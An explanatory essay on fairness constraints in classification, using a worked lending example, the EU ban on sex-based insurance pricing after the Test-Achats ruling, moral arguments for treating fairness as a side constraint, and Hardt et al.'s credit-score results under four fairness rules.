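# Fairness as a hard constraint: maximising accuracy within a limit set by a regulator

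## The problem: a lender, a regulator and a limit on unequal outcomes

A fairness constraint is a condition that a decision rule must meet, however accurate it is. Banks, employers and courts use rules that turn data about a person into a yes or a no, and these rules often produce different results for men and women, or for people of different races. A regulator can cap the difference and let the firm make its rule as accurate as possible within that limit. Machine-learning researchers have studied this arrangement as fair classification since the 2010s, and employment law has contained a version of it for much longer.

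Under this approach, a lender must keep unequal outcomes within the regulator's limit, however much accuracy it could gain by exceeding it. Other approaches weigh fairness against accuracy, so a large enough gain in accuracy can justify giving up some fairness. Defenders of the constraint therefore have to explain why fairness should take priority. They also have to deal with the fact that a lender can satisfy many fairness constraints perfectly by refusing every applicant.

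### Applicants, lender and regulator

Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, model a bank deciding whom to lend to, and they note that the same set-up fits student admissions, recruitment and the prediction of reoffending. Applicants differ in what the bank can observe (salary, employment history, assets), in which of two groups they belong to, and in whether they would repay a loan, which the bank cannot observe. The bank knows from past data how likely each kind of applicant is to repay, and it cares only about revenue. A regulator cares about how the two groups fare, but its only power is to limit which lending rules the bank may choose from.

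This division of labour makes the model useful because we can work out what the bank will do once the regulator has ruled out some policies, even if the bank acts only in its own interest.

Consider first a bank with no regulator. A repaid loan earns it some gain and a default costs it some loss, so lending to a person who repays with probability p brings in, on average,

p × gain − (1 − p) × loss.

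The expected profit on a loan is positive exactly when the probability of repayment, p, is greater than loss ÷ (gain + loss). The bank approves everyone above that cut-off and refuses everyone else, whatever their group. The cut-off is 2/3 if a default costs twice what a repaid loan earns, and 1/2 if the two amounts are equal. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, derive the same kind of single cut-off for any decision maker who prefers to accept people who will succeed and reject people who will not.

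The cut-off of 1/2 matters here because it is also the most accurate. If the bank gains one unit on each repaid loan and loses one on each default, its profit is the number of approved people who repay minus the number of approved people who default. The number of correct decisions is the number of approved people who repay plus the number of refused people who would have defaulted. This exceeds the profit by the number of would-be defaulters in the population, which no lending rule can change, so a rule that maximises one total also maximises the other. A bank that loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan will prefer a stricter rule than the most accurate one.

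In the model, the regulator has a definition of fairness and the will to enforce it, but real regulators vary. By August 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission had ended its enforcement of disparate-impact claims, in line with other federal agencies, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). Disparate impact is the legal name for a neutral practice that harms a protected group disproportionately and without sufficient justification. In October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for removing or narrowing three protections in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release by the National Consumer Law Center, whose lawyers represent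 the plaintiffs. A federal regulator who caps unequal lending outcomes is therefore largely hypothetical in the United States at the end of 2026, though the logic of the cap does not depend on such a regulator existing.

### Two hundred applicants

To illustrate the definitions, we can imagine two groups of 100 people applying for loans. The lender can sort them into three bands by their chance of repaying, and the groups differ only in how many people fall into each band.

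| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 50 |
| Expected to repay | 67 | 46 |

A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who have the outcome in question. Group A's is (50 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.2) ÷ 100, or 67%. The same calculation with group B's figures gives 46%.

A *classifier*, or decision rule, gives each person a yes or a no based on what the lender knows about them, and it may involve chance. Ben-Porat and his co-authors let the bank assign each kind of applicant any probability of approval between 0 and 1, so a lender could approve ten of the thirty people in a band by lot. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) also allow lotteries in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, because they can achieve combinations of accuracy and fairness that no fixed rule reaches.

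*Accuracy* is the share of decisions that are correct, meaning that the lender approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not. The most accurate rule for these 200 applicants is to approve everyone whose chance of repaying exceeds 0.5, which here means everyone in the top two bands. In group A, the lender approves 63 people who repay and refuses 16 who would not, for 79 correct decisions. In group B, it approves 36 who repay and refuses 40 who would not, for 76. The total is 155 correct decisions out of 200, or 77.5%.

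### Ways to measure the gap

Under this rule the lender approves 80 people in group A and 50 in group B. Whether that is unfair, and by how much, depends on the measure used to compare the groups.

*Demographic parity* requires the lender to approve each group at the same rate. Here the rates are 80% and 50%, a gap of 30 percentage points.

*Equal opportunity* requires the lender to approve the same share of the people who would repay in each group. That share is 63 ÷ 67, or 94%, in group A and 36 ÷ 46, or 78%, in group B, a gap of 16 percentage points.

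*Equalised odds* requires equal opportunity and applies the same condition to people who would default. Group A has 33 of them, and the lender approves 17 (52%). Group B has 54, and the lender approves 14 (26%), so the gap is 26 points.

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) because they thought demographic parity had two serious flaws, both of which the 200 applicants illustrate. The first is that it permits plainly bad treatment. A lender could approve the 50 best applicants in group A and the 50 worst in group B, and the approval rates would match exactly. This can happen without malice when a lender has little data on one group and guesses. The second flaw is that demographic parity can forbid perfectly accurate decisions. A lender who knew who would repay would approve 67 people in group A and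 46 in group B, which would break the rule. The same lender would satisfy equalised odds by approving every repayer and no defaulters in both groups.

These are good reasons to prefer equalised odds if one trusts the record of who repays. They are weaker if one thinks the base rates reflect past injustice, because a rule that takes the outcomes as given does not correct for that injustice.

The choice of fairness definition can decide whether a constraint helps the people it is meant for. Ben-Porat and colleagues give an example with a bank that loses two units on a default and earns one on a repaid loan. One group has three equal-sized bands, with repayment chances of 3/4, 3/4 and 1/4. The other group's three equal-sized bands have chances of 1, 0 and 0. Without regulation, the bank lends to two thirds of the first group and one third of the second, so the second group is worse off in access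 to loans. Equal opportunity instead compares lending among people who would repay, and by that standard the second group is favoured, because all of its good borrowers get loans compared with 6/7 of those in the first. The most profitable way for the bank to comply is to turn away a seventh of the second group's good borrowers, which cuts the share of that group with a loan from 1/3 to 2/7. If members of both groups simply value getting a loan, the constraint harms the group that was already worse off. Ben-Porat and colleagues also prove that the constraint never harms the disadvantaged group when the regulator's measure and people's actual interests agree on which group that is.

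Lawyers usually state the comparison as a ratio. The *impact ratio* is the approval rate of the less favoured group divided by that of the more favoured group, here 50 ÷ 80, or 0.625. New York City requires employers to calculate this ratio in an annual audit of automated hiring tools, but sets no minimum for it. In the worked example in the city's *Bias Audit* rule, an employer selects 48% of male applicants and 47% of female ones, a ratio of 0.979. The federal guideline on employee selection does set a threshold. Under its "four-fifths rule" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), agencies will generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The lender in the example would fall well below that threshold.

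### The problem written down

The regulator still has to choose the *tolerance*, the largest gap between groups that the constraint allows. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points on approval rates, a lender who approves 60% of group A must approve at least 50% of group B. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) uses the term this way. According to *FairGrad* (2022), whoever builds the classifier usually chooses the tolerance, but the law can also set it, as with the 80% rule.

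A tolerance in percentage points allows the same gap between two groups' approval rates whatever those rates are, but the gap allowed by a floor on their ratio depends on the favoured group's rate. A floor of 0.8 allows a gap of 16 points when that rate is 80%, but only 4 points when it is 20%.

One reason to allow a small gap in approval rates is that a lender sees only a sample of the people it will eventually judge. Agarwal and colleagues loosen their constraints slightly for this reason. Suppose a rule would approve exactly half of each group in the long run. In a sample of 100 people from each group, chance alone produces a difference in approval rates with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. A regulator who demanded a gap of zero in every batch of applications would therefore penalise lenders for chance differences.

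With the tolerance in place, the lender's task is:

**choose the rule with the highest accuracy among the rules whose gap between groups is at most the tolerance.**

Agarwal and colleagues generalise this by writing the limit on the gap as a list of linear inequalities on approval rates. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds can all be written this way. Some other definitions of fairness cannot, such as the requirement that approved people from each group repay at the same rate, because the set of approved people changes with the rule. If a regulator combines definitions that contradict one another, the paper's guarantees become vacuous.

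In optimisation theory, a rule is *feasible* if it satisfies the constraint. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) write in *Position* that solutions that violate the constraints are "inadmissible, regardless of their objective value". The 77.5% rule has a gap of 30 points in approval rates, so it is inadmissible under a tolerance of 10 points, however accurate it is.

A constraint is *binding* if the lender could be more accurate without it. A tolerance of 35 points on approval rates would not bind here, since the lender's preferred rule already complies. Whether a constraint binds also depends on how the regulator measures fairness. With a tolerance of 20 points, a demographic-parity constraint binds (the gap is 30), as does an equalised-odds constraint (26), but an equal-opportunity constraint does not (16).

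### A price in place of a limit, or nothing

With no rule at all, the lender approves the top two bands and goes home with 77.5%. Between that and a hard limit lies the *penalty*, a fixed charge for unfairness subtracted from accuracy. The lender then maximises

accuracy − weight × gap,

and someone has to choose the weight. Let it be 0.05. The unregulated rule now scores 77.5 − 0.05 × 30, or 76.0. A rule with no gap could displace it only by being right more than 76% of the time, and no such rule exists for these applicants. The lender accepts the charge and keeps the whole 30-point gap. That is how enough accuracy can buy unfairness.

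In theory, the three arrangements are closely related. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) proves that as the penalty weight grows from zero towards infinity, the best penalised rule moves from the unregulated rule to the rule under a hard constraint. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) includes a lemma, due to Menon and Williamson, showing that for each demographic parity or equal opportunity constraint, in difference or ratio form, some weight makes the penalised problem equivalent to the constrained one. The choice between a limit and a penalty might therefore seem to be only a matter of notation.

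Setting a penalty weight is not quite equivalent to setting a limit, because the lemma guarantees that a suitable weight exists without giving its value. Ramirez and colleagues report that people find the weight by trial and error. In one experiment they wanted a neural network with at least half of its connections switched off, and they had to solve the penalised problem seven times before the result was close to the target. A weight that works for one population will also give a different gap in another, so a regulator who prescribed the weight would not know what inequality would result. A regulator who prescribes the tolerance knows the inequality but not how much accuracy will be lost. Governments face a similar choice between capping pollution and taxing it.

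*The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) warns that, even at the right weight, a rule that is best for the penalised problem need not be best for the constrained one. This difficulty arises when each further point taken off the gap lowers accuracy by the same amount. The lender then closes none of the gap below a certain weight and all of it above that weight, while at exactly that weight many rules tie. This is true of the 200 applicants, so no weight reliably produces a gap of 10 points.

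Ramirez and colleagues care most about accountability. Their example is a classifier that is supposed to have no fairness gap. Under a penalty, a developer can lower the weight a little, accept a small gap in exchange for accuracy, and then report accuracy alone. The change looks like routine tuning. Under a constraint, the developer would have to raise the stated tolerance, which anyone can see and dispute. This seems right to the extent that someone outside the firm checks the figure, since a limit that nobody audits is as easy to ignore as a weight. They also concede that a penalty may suit a goal that is one preference among several. Their case for constraints applies only to non-negotiable requirements, and whether fairness in lending is non-negotiable is a moral and legal question rather than a mathematical one.

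### The rule that ignores everyone

A *constant predictor* gives everyone the same answer, whatever the lender knows about them. If decisions aren't random, there are only two constant predictors. Approving all 200 applicants is correct for the 113 who repay, an accuracy of 56.5%, and refusing all 200 is correct for the 87 who would not, an accuracy of 43.5%. In *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) call the higher score the trivial accuracy. It always equals the share of the population with the more common outcome. Here, a lender who uses the data properly and faces no regulatory limit beats it by 21 percentage points.

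If the lender approves everyone, the approval rate is 100% in both groups, among repayers and defaulters alike, so every gap is zero and the impact ratio is 1. If the lender refuses everyone, every gap is again zero, but the impact ratio is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. A constant predictor is therefore feasible under demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds at any tolerance, including zero. This is convenient for Ben-Porat and colleagues because the bank always has at least one permitted rule, refusing everyone, which makes its problem well defined.

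A critic of fairness constraints would object that if a lender can fully meet the requirement by ignoring everything about its applicants, the requirement does not seem to measure fairness at all. On this view, a regulator who insists on the requirement has no grounds to complain when a lender meets it that way.

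## The European ban on pricing insurance by sex: why a requirement may outrank accuracy

Whether that criticism succeeds depends partly on why a regulator would refuse to allow more unfairness in exchange for more accuracy. European insurance law contains such a refusal, and the court case behind it covers most of the arguments. Since 21 December 2012, insurers in the European Union have had to offer a man and a woman the same premium on a new policy if they differ only in sex, even where sex helps to predict what a customer will cost. It often does, because women live longer than men on average and men cause more of the serious road accidents. An insurer sets a price instead of giving a yes or a no, so accuracy here means how closely each premium tracks the claims the insurer should expect from that customer.

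### An exemption with no end date

The rule comes from Directive 2004/113, an EU law on the equal treatment of men and women in the sale of goods and services. Article 5(1) prohibited differences in individuals' premiums or benefits based on sex in new contracts after 21 December 2007. However, Article 5(2) let a country permit "proportionate differences" where sex was a determining factor in assessing risk, as long as it published accurate data and kept them up to date. The country had to review the decision after five years but was never required to end the exemption.

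Belgium used the exemption for life insurance. The consumer association Test-Achats and two men challenged the Belgian law. The men objected to paying more for life cover than women of the same age, according to *Injustice by Generalization*, a *German Law Journal* article on the case. Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the EU's highest court whether Article 5(2) was valid.

The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, defended the exemption. Equal treatment means treating comparable people alike and different people differently. The Council argued that if men and women present different risks, they are not comparable, and a law that lets insurers charge them differently merely avoids treating different cases alike.

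The European Court of Justice, in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), rejected this without disputing the statistics. The judges held that whether two people are comparable depends on the purpose of the law. This directive aimed at unisex pricing, and its preamble described the opt-out as an exemption from that rule, so the legislators had already assumed that men and women are comparable when they buy insurance. An exemption that could last indefinitely worked against the legislators' aim and was incompatible with Articles 21 and 23 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibit sex discrimination and require equality between men and women. The judges accepted that legislators may introduce equality gradually, with transitional periods or "derogations of limited scope". They therefore left Article 5(2) in force until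 21 December 2012, almost 22 months after the ruling.

The judges left legislators to decide when to act against discrimination, and held only that those who do act must act coherently. They did not weigh equality against accurate pricing, as the result might suggest. Even the coherence argument is open to question, because the directive contained both the unisex rule and the exemption. Its purpose could just as well have been unisex pricing except where sex matters to risk, and the exemption would then be consistent with it.

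Kokott (2010), the Court's independent adviser, made the broader argument in her opinion before the ruling, *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*. She argued that no European legislature could let health insurers charge by skin colour, even if it predicted skin cancer, and saw no reason why the ban on sex discrimination should protect people any less. Like race, sex is inseparable from the person, who has no influence over it. She added that life expectancy depends heavily on work, diet, smoking and other habits, and that insurers use sex as a substitute for these because it is easier to record. In her view, neither this convenience nor the prospect of higher premiums for some or even all customers justified the practice.

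Kokott accepted, however, that lawmakers can restrict fundamental rights, and that careful reasons may justify direct sex discrimination in limited circumstances. She also remarked that nobody in the case had argued that unisex rates would seriously endanger the finances of private insurance, which suggests that she might have considered such an argument.

### What the ban did to premiums

The industry had predicted large changes. In a 2010 study for the Association of British Insurers, the consultancy Oxera estimated that motor premiums would rise by almost 25% for women under 25 and fall by 10% for men of the same age. Oxera's later study of several countries, *Gender and insurance* (2011), forecast that 20-year-old women would pay at least 11% more for motor insurance, 40-year-old women would pay at least about 30% more for life insurance, and 65-year-old men would lose at least 5% of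 their annuity income.

Price changes after the ban look much milder than the forecasts. According to Newcastle University (2016), the comparison site GoCompare examined seven million quotes from November 2012 to November 2013 and found that premiums had fallen by £146 overall and had risen only for women aged 17 to 20, by £9. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, so it includes the effects of everything else that changed British premiums that year. The figures are also consistent with the direction of Oxera's forecast. If young women paid £9 more while the average customer paid £146 less, their premiums rose by about £155 relative to the average.

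*On the Demand Effects of Rate Regulation* (Jaspersen, Richter and Soika, 2015) uses data on 18,764 German contracts from 2011 to 2014 for variable annuities, which are pensions that invest the customer's savings in funds and later pay an income for life. The control group was the state-subsidised Riester contracts. German law had required unisex pricing for these since 2006, so the 2012 ban could not have changed their price. The study compared changes in the other contracts with changes in the Riester contracts.

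Buyers chose how risky a fund to hold, with a guaranteed minimum income in case it did badly. They also chose a guarantee period, during which the insurer would keep paying their heirs if they died early. Because women live longer, the minimum income costs more to provide for them and the payments to heirs cost less. Unisex pricing should therefore have drawn women towards riskier funds and shorter guarantee periods, and men towards safer funds and longer periods. Instead, the share of risky assets fell by more than three percentage points and the guarantee period by 0.83 years, with no significant difference between men and women. Jaspersen and colleagues suspect that hostile press coverage had convinced customers that unisex contracts were a bad deal for everybody, but they had no data to test this.

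Jaspersen and colleagues conclude that the ban did not produce the shift in demand that leads to *adverse selection*, in which low-risk customers leave, high-risk customers stay and premiums climb. That conclusion covers choices within a contract but not the decision to buy one. Women's share of buyers rose by more than a third in the contracts that had to change their pricing, which would be expected if annuities had become better value for women. The researchers distrust this figure because women's incomes were rising anyway, but the ban may still have affected who bought annuities.

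The evidence that customers switched is clearer in health insurance. Germany has a social insurance system that never priced by sex and a private one that did, so the ban made private insurance relatively cheaper for women. *The Effect of a Ban on Gender-Based Pricing on Risk Selection* (2018) used a German household survey and found that women became more likely, relative to men, to switch from social to private insurance.

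Insurers can also respond to a ban by changing the contracts they offer. *Redistribution by insurance market regulation* (Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild, 2009) models this response in the British market at a time when the law compelled many pensioners to buy annuities. In the model, it undoes up to half of the transfer from men to women that the ban would otherwise bring about. The ban thus has costs, and its benefits are smaller than its supporters might hope, but none of this evidence points to a collapse of the market.

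### Claims that a larger total cannot override

The moral case for a hard constraint is that some claims limit what anyone may do, even in pursuit of a good goal. Robert Nozick gave this idea its best-known form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Someone who cares about a right could treat it as a goal and try to minimise violations, which might mean violating one person's right to prevent five other violations. Or they could treat it as a *side constraint* and pursue whatever goals they like without violating it. A fairness constraint is a side constraint because it removes some decision rules from the lender's options without affecting how the lender ranks the rest. Defenders can borrow only this structure from Nozick, because his own constraints protect people against force, theft and fraud, and he would have objected to a government telling an insurer what to charge.

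Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), described rights as trumps over collective goals. A government may sacrifice a person's mere interest for a slightly larger benefit to others, but such a benefit is not enough to justify overriding a right. This fits Kokott's argument well, because a market in which every premium is a little closer to expected claims is the kind of diffuse collective good that Dworkin thought rights should override.

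In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls put principles of justice in what he called lexical order, meaning that a society must satisfy an earlier principle before it considers a later one. Fair equality of opportunity comes before efficiency and the total of advantages, so a society may not accept worse opportunities for some people in return for a richer economy. The one exception is for inequalities of opportunity that improve the opportunities of those who have less. Rawls was writing about access to offices and positions in society's main institutions, so his argument bears more directly on hiring than on car insurance, with lending somewhere in between.

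None of this shows that pricing by sex violates anyone's rights. The careful young man who pays for other men's accidents has the strongest complaint. But an insurer that ignores sex still charges him for other young people's accidents, and it now charges careful young women for young men's accidents too. All insurance pricing judges people by the record of a group, so Kokott has to explain why sex differs from other groupings. Lack of control cannot be the whole reason, since nobody controls their age either. Her answer is that age changes naturally and sex does not. One can add that everyone who lives long enough pays both the young driver's premium and the old driver's, whereas a man pays the male premium all his life. That seems a good reason to treat age and sex differently, though perhaps not to treat sex exactly like race.

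Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell reject the whole approach. In *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002) they argue that a policy should be judged only by how well off it leaves people. They had published a proof in 2001 that judging policies by any other standard will sometimes mean choosing one that is worse for everybody.

1. Suppose a regulator cares about something besides how well off people are. Then there must be two situations, X and Y, in which each person is equally well off but which the regulator ranks differently. Say the regulator prefers Y.
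2. Take a tiny amount of money from everyone in Y. If the amount is small enough, the regulator still prefers Y.
3. Everyone is now better off in X, so the regulator prefers a situation that is worse for every single person.

Step 2 assumes that tiny losses do not reverse the regulator's preference. This holds under a hard constraint, because if Y meets the constraint and X breaks it, the regulator will prefer Y however much money everyone loses. The proof therefore applies even more strongly.

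Defenders of the constraint have to accept that conclusion, but it is less damaging here than it looks. The ban on pricing by sex moved money from young women drivers to young men, and in life insurance from women to men, rather than making everyone worse off as the proof describes. The proof shows that the principle would give a bad answer in some possible case, but it does not settle whose side to take when some people gain and others lose, as usually happens with insurance and loans. The closest case to a loss for everyone is the German annuity result, in which both men and women bought less protection. Jaspersen and colleagues count that as a loss to consumers, but if bad publicity caused the drop, better publicity might reverse it.

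Kaplow and Shavell's position also allows an argument for the ban. If people dislike sex-based pricing, their dislike is part of their welfare and counts like any other preference. *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?* (Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler, 2014) offers some evidence of this dislike. It cites a survey in five European countries whose respondents generally accepted that premiums should differ with risk, but found sex and age the least acceptable reasons. A welfarist could support the ban because of this dislike alone, but that support would then depend on public opinion. A man who paid more because of his sex would have no complaint in a country where few people minded. Anyone who thinks he would still have a complaint there disagrees with Kaplow and Shavell, whatever they think of the ban.

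A different challenge is *threshold deontology*, the view that a constraint holds until respecting it would have very bad consequences, after which consequences decide. The legal philosopher Michael Moore has defended this view. Kokott's remark about the finances of private insurance fits it. Nozick's position also fits, though less clearly, since he declined to say whether side constraints might give way to avoid a catastrophe.

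Letting a limit give way past a threshold is a real concession, but it still differs from ordinary weighing of fairness against accuracy. Consider the 200 loan applicants from the first section. If the lender may treat the groups separately, it can approve the best 50 people in each and make 74.5% of decisions correctly, 3 points fewer than with no limit. Under a penalty weight of 0.05, the lender kept the whole 30-point gap in approval rates to avoid losing those 3 points. Under a limit that gives way only when compliance would lower accuracy by at least, say, 10 points, it would have to close the gap.

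Critics such as Larry Alexander object that any threshold is arbitrary, since it is strange for a constraint to hold firmly at a loss of 9.9 points and vanish at 10.1. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but it is less serious for a regulator, because the law contains many lines that are arbitrary at the margin and a regulator can publish the line in advance. The version with a threshold seems the easiest to defend, and no evidence from insurance suggests that the ban came near any plausible threshold.

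### Who sets the exchange rate

A second justification, which does not depend on rights, is that even if fairness can be traded against accuracy, a lender or insurer is the wrong party to do it. The firm keeps the gains from accuracy while other people bear the unfairness. If the regulator already considered the cost of compliance when setting the limit, a firm that breaks the limit because compliance is expensive counts that cost twice.

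Joseph Raz made the general point in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), using the example of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator considers the reasons on both sides and gives a decision that is meant to replace them. A party who then says "but I had a good case" has misunderstood the purpose of arbitration.

The argument is persuasive, but it does not by itself favour a limit over a penalty. If the regulator publishes the penalty weight and collects the charge, it still sets the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The argument rules out only a weight chosen by the firm. The choice between a public limit and a public charge depends on other considerations. Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that, when the regulator is unsure what compliance costs, a limit does better if the harm rises steeply as the breach grows, and a charge does better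 if the cost of compliance rises more steeply. Nobody has good estimates of either slope for unfair lending.

The argument also leaves the trade-off in place, but the regulator now makes it. For the 200 applicants, each extra point of tolerance on approval rates allows the lender a tenth of a point more accuracy, so a regulator who chooses a tolerance of 10 points over zero accepts a 10-point gap in return for one point of accuracy. The choice of definition matters at least as much. At a tolerance of 20 points, a regulator who chose equal opportunity over demographic parity would place no constraint on this lender. Kaplow and Shavell could accept the whole institutional argument, which concerns who decides, and still insist that the regulator choose the definition and tolerance on the basis of welfare alone.

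The European directive shows how much weighing such decisions involve. Legislators had to settle which contracts to cover (private insurance, but not occupational pensions), when the rules would start, and whether pregnancy costs could affect premiums (they could not). Article 5(2) also came from this weighing, and it put accuracy first by letting insurers price by sex where the statistics were good enough. The Court then struck it down. The institutional argument alone would therefore have supported an insurer who priced by sex in 2010, because the legislators had considered the matter and allowed it. Explaining why judges should have overruled them takes an argument about rights, or at least about coherence.

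Deference to the regulator also depends on the regulator having studied the question. Kokott found no sign in the directive's preamble that the Council had considered the social and behavioural causes of differences in life expectancy. A firm has less reason to defer to a limit that a legislature copied from another country or settled in a hurried compromise. Even then, the firm should usually ask for a change or an exemption, as it would under threshold deontology if compliance threatened to ruin it. If the firm could decide for itself that the threshold had been reached, it would again be deciding how much fairness to give up for accuracy.

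### A limit that outsiders can check

The practical argument for a fixed limit is accountability, which Ramirez and colleagues also raised against penalties. People outside the firm can check whether it obeys a fixed limit, but not how it privately weighed fairness against accuracy. If an insurer reports that it considered fairness and concluded that accuracy mattered more, a supervisor can hardly show that this is false. If the rule is that sex may not affect the price, the supervisor can request two quotes that differ only in the customer's sex and compare them.

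Kaplow and Shavell do not object to this kind of argument, because simple rules often produce better results than case-by-case judgement by people with an interest in the answer. It is therefore the least controversial of the justifications, but also the most dependent on circumstances. If firms had to disclose their data and the weight they put on fairness, a supervisor could also audit how they balanced fairness against accuracy, and the case for a fixed limit would weaken.

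The argument also counts against a cost threshold above which firms can claim an exemption. Such an exemption rewards the highest estimate, and firms know more about their costs than supervisors do. The forecasts before the European ban came from a study that insurers had commissioned. They may have been honest, but the ones for motor insurance already differ, from 11% or more for 20-year-old women to almost 25% for women under 25 in Britain. Three years after the ruling, the exact movement in premiums was still difficult to determine, according to an answer in the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2014). A regulator that wants a threshold should therefore measure the cost itself or require the firm to prove it.

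A rule that is easy to check can still be easy to get round. The Geneva Association (2014), an insurance research body, describes how an insurer can pay its agents higher commissions for bringing in customers of the lower-risk sex. Its quotes would be the same for men and women, but it would still be selecting customers by sex.

### Limiting what goes in and limiting what comes out

The European ban limits the inputs to a decision. Insurers may not use sex, but they may use other things that predict risk, and the European Commission (2012) gave driving behaviour as an example. Demographic parity instead limits the results, regardless of what information the lender uses. A firm can satisfy either constraint while badly violating the other.

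Banning sex as a pricing factor did not close the gap between men's and women's car insurance premiums in Britain. Eight years after the ban, men paid £581 a year on average and women £460, according to *Men 'pay £121' more for car insurance than women*, a report on nearly 15 million enquiries through the comparison site MoneySuperMarket. Men were more likely to drive cars that were expensive to insure and to work in jobs that attract high premiums. Such a gap can exist even if every insurer complies, because the ban did not require equal averages.

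Some of the gap might nevertheless reflect sex indirectly, through other variables that correlate with it. Aseervatham and colleagues tested for this using about 37,700 motor liability contracts that one German insurer held in 2011, before the ban. They first reconstructed the insurer's price formula with sex included. Men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 a year more than otherwise similar women, while women aged 71 to 75 paid about €37 more than similar men. They then removed sex and estimated the formula again. Its predictions matched actual premiums almost as well as before, with the correlation falling only from 0.838 to 0.836.

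Little changed for two reasons. Men and women had already paid roughly the same over most of the age range, and among the young, other variables partly substituted for sex. Men aged 21 to 25 drove cars with an average engine power of 78 kilowatts, compared with 59 for women of that age, so once sex was removed, the formula could put more weight on engine power.

To separate the two, Aseervatham and colleagues used a method proposed by Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor. It keeps sex in the formula while estimating the other weights, so that the weight on engine power, for example, reflects only what engine power itself predicts. It then charges everyone an average of the male and female prices. Compared with this neutral benchmark, simply deleting sex made almost no difference to middle-aged drivers' prices but left young women paying noticeably less. The study compares price formulas rather than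 claims, because the researchers had too few accidents to estimate risk directly. Its finding that deleting sex loses almost no accuracy therefore applies to reproducing an insurer's prices, not to predicting accidents.

Aseervatham and colleagues call it ironic that, under the benchmark, an insurer has to record customers' sex in order to remove its influence. A strict limit on inputs can make it harder to detect what the limit prohibits. European guidelines allow factors correlated with sex "as long as they are true risk factors in their own right", but give no numerical test. The law firm Pinsent Masons warns that putting more weight on occupation or car type might amount to indirect discrimination, and that an obvious stand-in for sex, such as shoe size, would be unlawful. Supervisors have to use judgement on factors that fall between shoe size and engine power, so the ban is harder to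 check than it first appears.

The two kinds of limit can also conflict. The most accurate rule for the 200 loan applicants never looks at group membership, so it meets an input limit perfectly and still leaves the 30-point gap. Now suppose the regulator demands equal approval rates as well, while still forbidding the lender to use group membership. The lender can only choose an approval rate for each band and apply it to both groups. Group A has 30 more people than group B in the top band, 30 fewer in the bottom one and the same number in the middle. The gap in approval rates is therefore

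0.3 × (approval rate in the top band − approval rate in the bottom band).

To bring it to zero, the lender must approve people with a 20% chance of repaying exactly as often as people with a 90% chance. The most accurate way to do that is to approve all 200 applicants, which gives 56.5% accuracy. The lender who could use group membership met the same requirement with 74.5% accuracy. Almost all of the loss in accuracy comes from requiring equal results without letting the lender use group membership to achieve them.

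This affects which moral arguments a regulator can use. Kokott objects to treating people differently because of a characteristic they cannot change. Her objection supports a ban on using that characteristic, and it counts against a lender who meets demographic parity by setting different cut-offs for different groups. A regulator who wants equal approval rates needs a different claim, about how institutions should distribute opportunities among groups, and Rawls offers more support for that claim than Kokott's opinion does.

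## Credit scores under four fairness rules: what constrained optimisation implies

A lender who has to equalise results across groups will usually set a different cut-off for each. The cost depends on which results the regulator chooses, and the best-known estimate comes from American credit scores.

### Four rules for one lender

Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds in 2016 and tested them on a sample of 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, taken from a Federal Reserve report to Congress. The scores run from 300 to 850 and predict credit risk. A person counted as a defaulter if they left any debt unpaid for at least 90 days during the next 18 to 24 months. The researchers compared four groups: Asian, black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people.

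Banks commonly used a score of 620 as the cut-off for prime-rate loans, which corresponded to an 18% chance of defaulting on at least one account. Hardt and colleagues therefore assumed a lender that breaks even on a borrower with an 82% chance of not defaulting. By the formula in the first section, loss ÷ (gain + loss), this lender loses about 4.6 times as much on a default as it earns on a loan that is repaid.

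With no fairness rule, this lender maximises profit by setting a different score cut-off for each race, because the same score can correspond to different default rates in different groups. The table compares its profit under four fairness rules with that maximum.

| Rule | What must be the same for every group | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind cut-off | The score an applicant needs | 99.3% |
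| Equal opportunity | Approval rate among people who would not default | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | That rate, and the approval rate among people who would default | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Approval rate among all applicants | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule cost the lender almost nothing but did little for fairness as Hardt and colleagues define it. Among people who would not have defaulted, black people had a much harder time qualifying than white or Asian people. Demographic parity reversed that pattern and cost 30% of the profit, while equal opportunity cost 7%.

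Equalised odds is expensive for the lender because the scores predicted default better for white people than for the minority groups. Under equal opportunity, the lender can still use its better information about white applicants to turn down those who would default. Under equalised odds, it must also approve defaulters at the same rate in every group, so it has to classify every group as badly as the one whose defaults it predicts least accurately.

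Hardt and colleagues also argue that equal opportunity gives lenders an incentive to classify every group well. Without it, a profit-maximising lender may find that classifying a small group well is not worth the effort, and good borrowers in that group are then refused loans. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of good borrowers in every group, so the lender bears the cost of the resulting bad loans and can reduce it by collecting better data. This argument seems strong wherever better data exist.

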